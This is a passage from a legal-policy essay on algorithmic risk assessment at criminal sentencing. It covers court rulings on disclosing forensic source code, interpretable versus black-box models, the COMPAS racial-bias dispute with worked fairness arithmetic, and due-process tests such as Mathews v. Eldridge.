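| State v. Chun (New Jersey, 2008) | Breathalyser | Ordered; outside analysis found significant errors |
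| Commonwealth v. Foley (Pennsylvania, 2012) | DNA analysis | Refused |
| Chubbs (California, 2015) | Forensic program | Appeals court overturned an order for disclosure |
| United States v. Johnson (federal court, New York, 2016) | DNA analysis | Ordered |
| State v. Pickett (New Jersey, 2021) | DNA analysis | Ordered, under a protective order |
| People v. Wakefield (New York, 2022) | DNA analysis | Refused without a "particularized" need |
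| State v. Arteaga (New Jersey, 2023) | Facial recognition | Ordered |

Courts in Ohio and Washington State have also refused access, according to ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*. In *Foley*, the Pennsylvania court reasoned that nobody could market the software if it were available for free. That would be a good argument against publishing the code, but not against letting an expert read it under a protective order.

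The Johnson order concerned the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program that New York City's medical examiner developed to interpret mixtures of several people's DNA. Earlier, in People v. Collins (2015), prosecutors wanted to tell a jury that one mixture was 972,000 times more probable if Collins's DNA was in it. The judge excluded the evidence and called the program a "black box" that defence experts could not use to test their own theories. Other New York judges had admitted such evidence. After the federal judge in Johnson ordered disclosure in 2016, experts found serious flaws, including in how the program grouped people by race, and the medical examiner's office stopped using it. In 2019 a New York judge suggested reviewing the convictions that resulted from it.

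In that dispute, the city had written the program itself and refused to disclose it, so no private company was protecting its profits. Villasenor and Foggo word their transparency principle as a limit on companies and trade-secret law, so it would not clearly apply to a public agency. *Law Enforcement Privilege* describes a separate ground for secrecy, a common-law doctrine that lets police use the results of secret investigative methods without explaining how the methods work. Villasenor and Foggo's due process argument is equally strong against a state that writes its own risk tool, and their principle should explicitly cover that case.

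Prosecutors and developers often answer a request for code with evidence that the software is reliable. In Wakefield, New York's highest court accepted such evidence, although it acknowledged that the developer had been involved in many of the validation studies. The New Jersey court in Pickett held instead that a judge needs independent analysis of the code to decide whether the software is reliable. Pickett is more persuasive. Outsiders found the errors in the breathalyser and the Forensic Statistical Tool by examining the code, and Garrett and Rudin cite research showing that judges have relied on laboratory tests poorly suited to finding coding errors. Even a program that works well on average can also fail in a particular case.

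Even when a court recognises the right, delay can defeat it. Duke Law reports that Arteaga, whom facial recognition software had linked to a robbery, spent nearly four years in pretrial detention while he fought for information about the system.

These rulings do not automatically apply at sentencing. The decision in Pickett depended on whether the prosecution's evidence was reliable enough for a trial, and most courts do not apply that test to a presentence report. However, the cases show that companies can disclose source code under court supervision, which weakens any claim that disclosure is impractical.

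### What disclosure leaves unexplained

Villasenor and Foggo concede that a defendant may still understand little about the algorithm even if a court orders disclosure and the company delivers tens of thousands of lines of code. They also cite research on "strategic opacity", in which an organisation releases so much material that readers miss the important part. They answer that even imperfect disclosure gives a defendant much more than secrecy does. That is true, but a court can do better by specifying what the company must hand over. The order in Pickett covered the documentation of the software's development as well as the code.

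Some models would be hard to understand even with good documentation. In 2020 Villasenor and Foggo were cautiously optimistic that many risk tools would not be that complex, and that a partial understanding would often be enough to confirm or rebut a particular complaint. This still seems right for the questionnaire-based tools that courts commonly use.

Garrett and Rudin want more than access. They call a model transparent if its developer shares the formula, and interpretable, or a "glass box", if people can follow how it reached a particular result. A published formula can be too complicated for anyone to follow. Their example of an interpretable model is a pretrial checklist from New Mexico that rates the risk of new criminal activity on a scale of up to 13 points:

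| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | 2 |
| Pending charge at the time of the offence | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Failures to appear in court in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Earlier sentence of incarceration | 2 |

A 22-year-old with a pending charge, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date scores 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7. If the pending charge belongs to somebody else, the correct score is 4. A lawyer can work this out without an expert, a protective order or a special room, which removes much of the expense that troubles Villasenor and Foggo. The checklist does not show why a pending charge counts three times as much as a felony conviction. Garrett and Rudin acknowledge that a judge may see the weights without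 knowing how the data produced them or how accurate they are.

To check that, outsiders may also need the data the developer used to derive the weights. Villasenor and Foggo's snapshot does not clearly include these data, since the algorithm may no longer use them when it scores a defendant. Garrett and Rudin note that Loomis asked for the source code of COMPAS but not for information about how the company had developed it from its data.

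Disclosing a black-box model would leave more unexplained. An expert with a working snapshot could change one input at a time and see how the score changes. This could prove that a mistaken arrest raised the score, which may be all that a claim of materially inaccurate information requires. But it would not show whether treating a combination of facts as dangerous was justified. The expert might also miss a defect that appears only in untested combinations of inputs.

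Villasenor and Foggo suggest using other algorithms to analyse a model that people cannot understand. Garrett and Rudin distrust explanations produced after the fact, because different methods often disagree and nobody can tell which is right. Such explanations also tend to be wrong in close cases. At sentencing, close cases would include people on the border between medium and high risk, who have the most to gain from a correct explanation.

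Garrett and Rudin say that black-box models do not predict better than interpretable ones in criminal justice, although that is the usual argument for using them. Whether someone will commit another crime depends on many unpredictable circumstances, so a large number of different models will predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. They therefore want courts to presume that AI in criminal cases must be interpretable. To get an exception, a government would have to show something like a compelling interest, such as national security or a proven gain in accuracy that no interpretable model could match.

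Garrett extended the constitutional argument beyond criminal cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Procedural Due Process* (2025). According to Duke Law, Garrett argues that a black-box system gives no notice, because the person affected cannot learn which factors it used, and that governments often fail to test their systems for reliability.

The policy case for interpretable tools is very strong if they predict equally well, but the argument that due process already requires them at sentencing is weaker. Garrett and Rudin themselves say that due process is less demanding at sentencing than at trial, and federal appeals courts have let judges consider a probation officer's recommendation that the defendant never sees. Villasenor and Foggo ask for less, and a court could grant their request without deciding which kinds of model a state may buy.

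### Legislation

Legislatures have done little about disclosure and even less about interpretability. In 2019, Idaho passed the first state law aimed specifically at making risk assessment tools more open, accountable and explainable. Villasenor and Foggo mention it in a footnote. The law concerns pretrial tools, so it does not settle what a defendant may see at sentencing.

The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act would have stopped companies from using trade secrets to withhold algorithms in criminal cases and had the National Institute of Standards and Technology vet the algorithms. Wexler (2025) writes in a curriculum vitae that the bill has twice proposed to codify the 2018 article's argument. Representatives Mark Takano and Dwight Evans reintroduced it in April 2021, but Congress had not passed it when Garrett and Rudin published their article in 2024.

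Garrett and Rudin knew of no American law or bill that required interpretable AI in criminal cases. Washington State's detailed rules on facial recognition require agencies to tell defendants before trial that they used it and to publish reports on the data involved, but an agency can comply and still use a system that nobody in court understands. The First Step Act of 2018 ordered a new risk tool for deciding which federal prisoners could qualify for early release. The Act called for outside researchers to review the design and for annual validation, but did not require the tool to be interpretable. The developers have since shared only limited information about the tool, and have disclosed that they found errors in its design.

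## Testing scores for accuracy, bias and change over time

A defendant with full access to the algorithm may still be unable to show that the score was wrong. If a tool puts someone's chance of committing another crime at 70 percent and that person never does, the estimate may still have been sound, because three in ten people with that score would be expected not to reoffend. Nobody at the sentencing hearing yet knows whether the defendant will reoffend, and a person who goes to prison partly because of the score has little chance to disprove it by behaving well outside.

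Villasenor and Foggo conclude that accuracy can be judged only across a large group and over a long time. They imagine 100 people whom an algorithm rates as high-risk. If only five had reoffended many years later, the label would be plainly wrong. But this test works only if "high" stands for some rate of reoffending. COMPAS ranks people from one to ten against a national sample, and a rank doesn't specify a rate. If only 1 percent of everyone else reoffended, a group with a 5 percent rate would still be the high-risk group. A court that wants testable scores should make the manufacturer state the rate that each band represents.

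The group test suits a static algorithm, which scores many people over many years. An algorithm that changes every week goes through 104 versions in two years, and each version scores only one week's defendants. Villasenor and Foggo say this makes historical testing impossible, which is slightly too strong. A researcher could pool all the versions and check whether people rated high-risk reoffended more often than people rated low-risk. But good pooled results would not show that the version used on a particular defendant was sound. To test that version, an expert would need its snapshot to run on people whose later history is known.

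Only the defendant has much reason to question a score's accuracy. Villasenor and Foggo point out that a court that has adopted a tool presumably believes it is accurate, and that the prosecution gains nothing by disputing it. They also acknowledge that large data sets nearly always contain some errors, but leave open how serious those errors must be before a score counts as materially inaccurate.

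### Scientific validity

At trial, a lawyer who doubts a scientific method can ask the judge to exclude it. The federal standard comes from Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), in which the Supreme Court interpreted Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the rule on expert witnesses. The Court named four considerations:

- whether the method is testable and anyone has tested it
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
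- its known or potential error rate, and the standards that control its use
- whether the scientific community generally accepts it

In 2020, Villasenor and Foggo thought AI-based risk assessment at sentencing fell well short on all four Daubert factors. They knew of no large independent tests and few peer-reviewed papers, could not say how often the tools would err, and saw nothing close to general acceptance. They were judging a category of tools that had barely appeared. COMPAS would do better on testing and publication, because researchers have studied it intensively. A judge applying Daubert would have to assess a particular version of a specific tool, since "AI-based risk assessment" as a whole has no error rate.

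Daubert does not bind judges at sentencing, where the federal rules on expert evidence do not apply. In Malenchik, the defendant argued that the LSI-R was scientifically unreliable under Indiana's own Rule 702, but the Indiana Supreme Court held that the rule did not apply. In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for comment, which would hold machine-generated evidence to the federal Rule 702 standard when a party offers it without an expert. The proposed rule would not apply at sentencing either unless Rule 1101, which exempts sentencing, were also changed.

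Villasenor and Foggo nevertheless think due process must exclude some methods. If a self-described mind reader submitted a risk assessment to a sentencing judge, the defendant could surely have it blocked, though probably not by citing Daubert. A badly designed algorithm is better than a mind reader, but perhaps not by much, so they argue that a defendant should be able to question the validity of the specific tool. The argument is sound, but it does not establish how inaccurate a tool must be before its scores become inadmissible.

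### How race and gender enter the score

A tool can be accurate on average and still disadvantage one group. The Constitution forbids judges from basing a sentence on race, and appeals courts enforce similar limits strictly. In United States v. Onwuemene (1991), the Eighth Circuit ordered a new sentencing because the judge had considered the defendant's foreign nationality. In Buck v. Davis (2017), a psychologist called by the defence told a Texas jury that Buck was statistically more likely to be violent because he was black, and the jury sentenced him to death. The Supreme Court ruled for Buck because his own lawyer had failed him by eliciting this testimony.

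A defendant's race can affect a risk score through other inputs, even though manufacturers are unlikely to ask for it directly. The Iowa Risk Revised tool, for example, uses employment, housing, the current conviction and earlier convictions, and Villasenor and Foggo note that racial discrimination has affected all of these. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents are arrested more often for the same conduct. A defendant's wealth can also affect the score. An overworked public defender may press a client to accept a plea bargain that a well-paid lawyer would have advised against, and the resulting conviction raises the next risk score.

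Stanford Law School's *Rethinking Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes research in which adding a defendant's zip code made common algorithms better at predicting re-arrest but worse at predicting actual reoffending, because policing differs between neighbourhoods. A validation study that counts only re-arrests would record the added zip code as an improvement.

COMPAS explicitly takes gender into account. In State v. Harris (2010), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that judges may not rely on race or gender "at all" in imposing a sentence. Six years later, in Loomis, the same court accepted COMPAS's use of gender because a tool that ignores it "will misclassify both genders". If men reoffend more often than women, a tool that treats them alike will overstate the risk for women and understate it for men.

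That is a good statistical argument, but it would equally justify letting a tool use race wherever race improved the prediction. The Supreme Court was also wary of such reasoning in Craig v. Boren (1976), when it struck down an Oklahoma law that set different minimum ages for men and women to buy alcohol and refused to let "loose-fitting generalities" about groups override equal protection. Villasenor and Foggo cite Craig as a warning against relying on correlations, but they accept that an algorithm might legitimately use race or gender to correct a known bias in its data.

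### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, carried out the best-known test of a risk tool for racial bias. They obtained the COMPAS scores of roughly ten thousand people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether those people reoffended over the next two years. According to *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), ProPublica counted scores of one to four as low-risk and five to ten as high-risk. Huq (2019), in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, reports that among defendants who had not reoffended, the tool had rated 45 percent of black defendants as high-risk, against 23 percent of white defendants. The disparity remained after ProPublica controlled for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and gender.

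Northpointe replied that black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, a property called calibration. It also disputed how ProPublica had divided low from high risk. Both sides' main findings can be true, because ProPublica measured what share of people who did not reoffend had been scored as high risk, while Northpointe measured what share of people with a given score reoffended.

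Later work on the same county has examined violence, which is harder to predict because it is rarer. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) finds that about 47 percent of the people whom COMPAS flagged for violent recidivism went on to commit a violent offence, compared with 17.3 percent of all defendants in the data. ProPublica had reported 20 percent for the flagged group. A gap this large between analyses of the same tool suggests that a court should ask which scores each analyst treated as a prediction of violence.

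Even the better result depends on how common violence is. Only 2 to 5 percent of defendants are typically re-arrested for a violent felony before trial. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* calculates that if COMPAS separated these defendants equally well, 18 percent of those flagged would commit such an offence if the re-arrest rate were 5 percent, and only 8 percent if it were 2 percent. An overall accuracy figure can conceal this. In the Broward data, someone who rated every defendant as low-risk for violence would have been correct about 83 percent of the time without identifying any of the violent reoffenders.

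In the same analysis, the racial gap is wider for violence than the gap ProPublica found for crime in general. Among people who committed no violent offence, COMPAS had flagged 14.2 percent of black defendants and 4.9 percent of white defendants. Black defendants had 1.8 times as many risk factors on average but 2.9 times the rate of false alarms. The paper suggests that heavier surveillance may add risk factors and so multiply errors, but it offers the comparison as an illustration, not as proof of the cause.

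### Why the error rates diverge

Arithmetic accounts for some of the disparity. Villasenor and Foggo refer readers to *Algorithms and Fairness*, an article they wrote with the engineer Pratyush Garg. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020), a companion paper, sets out the mathematics.

Take two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 will reoffend, and in group B, 20 will. A tool flags 80 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 80 percent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend.

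| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend, flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Reoffend, not flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Do not reoffend, flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Do not reoffend, not flagged | 40 | 76 |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who do not reoffend. A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as a harmless person in group B, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends and precision is the share of flagged people who do, then:

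False positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × share of reoffenders flagged

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. Only the first term differs between the groups.

In the COMPAS data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. If the tool had flagged the same share of reoffenders in each group with the same precision, the formula would give black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The ratio in ProPublica's figures is almost 2, so the different rates of reoffending account for much of the gap in false positive rates but not all of it.

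Garg and colleagues show that, when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can give both groups equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal shares of reoffenders flagged. Other combinations are possible but have drawbacks. If the tool in the example had to flag 20 people in each group with 80 percent precision, it would find 16 of the 20 reoffenders in group B but only 16 of the 50 in group A. They also show that calibration doesn't guarantee equal precision once someone converts scores into bands. In their loan example, people with the same score are equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to. Yet 67 percent of the positive predictions are correct for one group and 58 percent for the other, because more people in the second group score near the cut-off. Northpointe's reply is therefore weaker when a judge reads only "high" or "low".

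Scholars disagree about whether unequal false positive rates are unfair. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains how the rate can fall without anyone being treated better. If police arrested 50 more harmless people from group A and the tool rated them all low-risk, the group's false positive rate would fall from 20 to 10 percent, but the same ten people would still be wrongly flagged. Huq would ask whether a tool places a net burden on a racial minority over time. Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) compares the groups' ratios of false positives to false negatives and treats a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness. The tool in the example passes that test because the ratio is one to one in each group.

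All these measures assume that the records of reoffending are right. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) explores what would follow if white defendants had really reoffended as often as black defendants but escaped detection more. Some pattern of hidden offences could make any one error measure equal for the two groups, but each measure would need a different pattern. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistics have at best an unclear relation to what happens to people. At sentencing, the same false alarm could lead to a treatment programme or a longer prison term, depending on the judge. A defendant challenging a sentence for racial bias would therefore need evidence about both the scores and how judges used them.

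### The same person in March and October

The third principle, consistency, concerns differences over time. Villasenor and Foggo imagine two defendants with identical inputs, one scored in March and the other in October. A fixed algorithm would give both the same score, but one that has learned and improved in between may rate the first defendant high-risk and the second medium-risk. They argue that the first defendant has a due process claim because that defendant was in effect penalized for being assessed early.

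Villasenor and Foggo propose keeping a record of many defendants' inputs and scores over time, which would make the change detectable without access to the algorithm. Such a record exposes few trade secrets and can also reveal racial disparities. However, few defendants may have exactly the same inputs, since a tool with only 20 yes-or-no questions allows more than a million different profiles. A more practical check is to run the stored March inputs through the October version and count how many people change risk band. The manufacturer could do this without disclosing its code, provided someone verified which version it ran. The record should also include the version number and whether each person later reoffended, because inputs and scores alone can show that the tool changed but not whether it improved.

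Villasenor and Foggo would have old scores recalculated only after large changes with serious effects on them, because recalculating after every update would never end if the algorithm changed every few days. Their clearest case is a software flaw that substantially overstated risk. Besides fixing it for future defendants, somebody must work out what earlier defendants would have scored without it. Whether to recalculate should depend on how many people would move to a lower risk band, since a one-character correction to the code can alter thousands of scores.

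Richard Re, then a law professor at UCLA, objected in an email to Villasenor that courts dislike treating technology as exceptional and have long tolerated inconsistency in human risk assessments. Two probation officers, for example, could always reach different opinions about the same person. Villasenor and Foggo reply that digital records make inconsistencies far easier to find, and that courts should not ignore glaring ones merely because they were harder to find with older methods. Their reply is convincing when the inconsistency comes from a software flaw, but less so when it comes from gradual improvement, because a judge who learns more about addiction does not reopen earlier sentences.

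A later, lower score does not by itself prove that the earlier one was materially inaccurate. The new version might be worse. Or each score might have been right when the tool produced it, because the manufacturer moved the boundary between medium and high risk or because crime fell. Even if the new version is better, it can be unclear whether the earlier score was materially inaccurate. Suppose the March version gives 100 people a 40 percent risk of reoffending, and 40 of them reoffend. The October version gives half of them 60 percent and the other half 20 percent, and both figures also prove correct. For someone in the lower-risk half, the March score was true of the group but gave the judge much less information than the October score would have.

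Tucker only partly supports such a defendant. The Supreme Court allowed a defendant to challenge his sentence because of facts learned later, but the two prior convictions in that case had been invalid all along. A score produced by flawed software is comparable, because it was never what the method should have produced. A score from an older method that worked as designed is harder to call false. Villasenor and Foggo treat these two kinds of score too much alike.

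Flaws of this kind are a practical concern. The developers of PATTERN, the tool that the First Step Act ordered for federal prisoners, found errors in its design. PATTERN combines fixed facts, such as age and the crime of conviction, with changeable ones, such as taking part in education or drug treatment. Because it is used for people already in prison, officials can correct a score and reconsider eligibility for early release while the person is still there. By contrast, a sentencing judge normally uses a score once, and the sentence stands unless a court reopens it.

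### Mathews v. Eldridge and the cost of the safeguards

Villasenor and Foggo apply the test from Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), a case about ending disability benefits without a hearing, to show that due process requires all three principles. Under this test, a court weighs the private interest at stake and the government's interest, including the cost of further safeguards. It also weighs the risk that existing procedures will wrongly take away the private interest, and the likely value of those safeguards.

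The private interest is liberty, or life in a capital case, and could hardly be greater. Villasenor and Foggo argue that a score that is much too high can easily lead to a harsher sentence, and that the three principles would help to prevent this. They are probably right, but nobody outside the companies knows how often such scores occur. This secrecy makes the risk of error hard to measure, which is itself a reason to allow more inspection.

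Villasenor and Foggo expect the extra burden on government to be modest compared with the complexity of running a trial. They expect manufacturers to pass on the expense of protective orders, making the tools slightly more expensive. But most defendants never have a trial. Villasenor and Foggo themselves cite an estimate that 90 to 95 percent of public defenders' clients plead guilty, as Loomis and Walls in effect did. A dispute over source code is a large addition to a short sentencing hearing.

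The estimate is more plausible for some of the principles than for others. Storing snapshots is cheap. Disclosure is expensive, but only in cases where someone asks for it. Consistency could cost the most, because recalculating a thousand scores might take minutes but resentencing the people affected could require a thousand hearings. Still, a state would find it awkward to cite that expense as an objection, since it would arise only if the tool had misjudged a great many people.

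It is also doubtful whether Mathews governs criminal sentencing. In Medina v. California (1992), which concerned who must prove that a defendant is unfit to stand trial, the Supreme Court declined to use the Mathews test for state rules of criminal procedure. It asked instead whether the rule offended a deeply rooted principle of justice, which is much harder for a defendant to show. The Court did apply Mathews in Nelson v. Colorado (2017), but that case concerned refunds of money people had paid because of convictions that were later overturned, and no criminal process remained.

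Villasenor and Foggo do not discuss Medina, which a state would certainly cite because sentencing is part of the criminal process. Auditability and transparency could meet Medina's stricter test as ways to enforce the right to accurate information, a right the Supreme Court recognised in Townsend decades before Mathews. Consistency has no comparable history, since courts have always accepted that two judges may sentence similar people differently.
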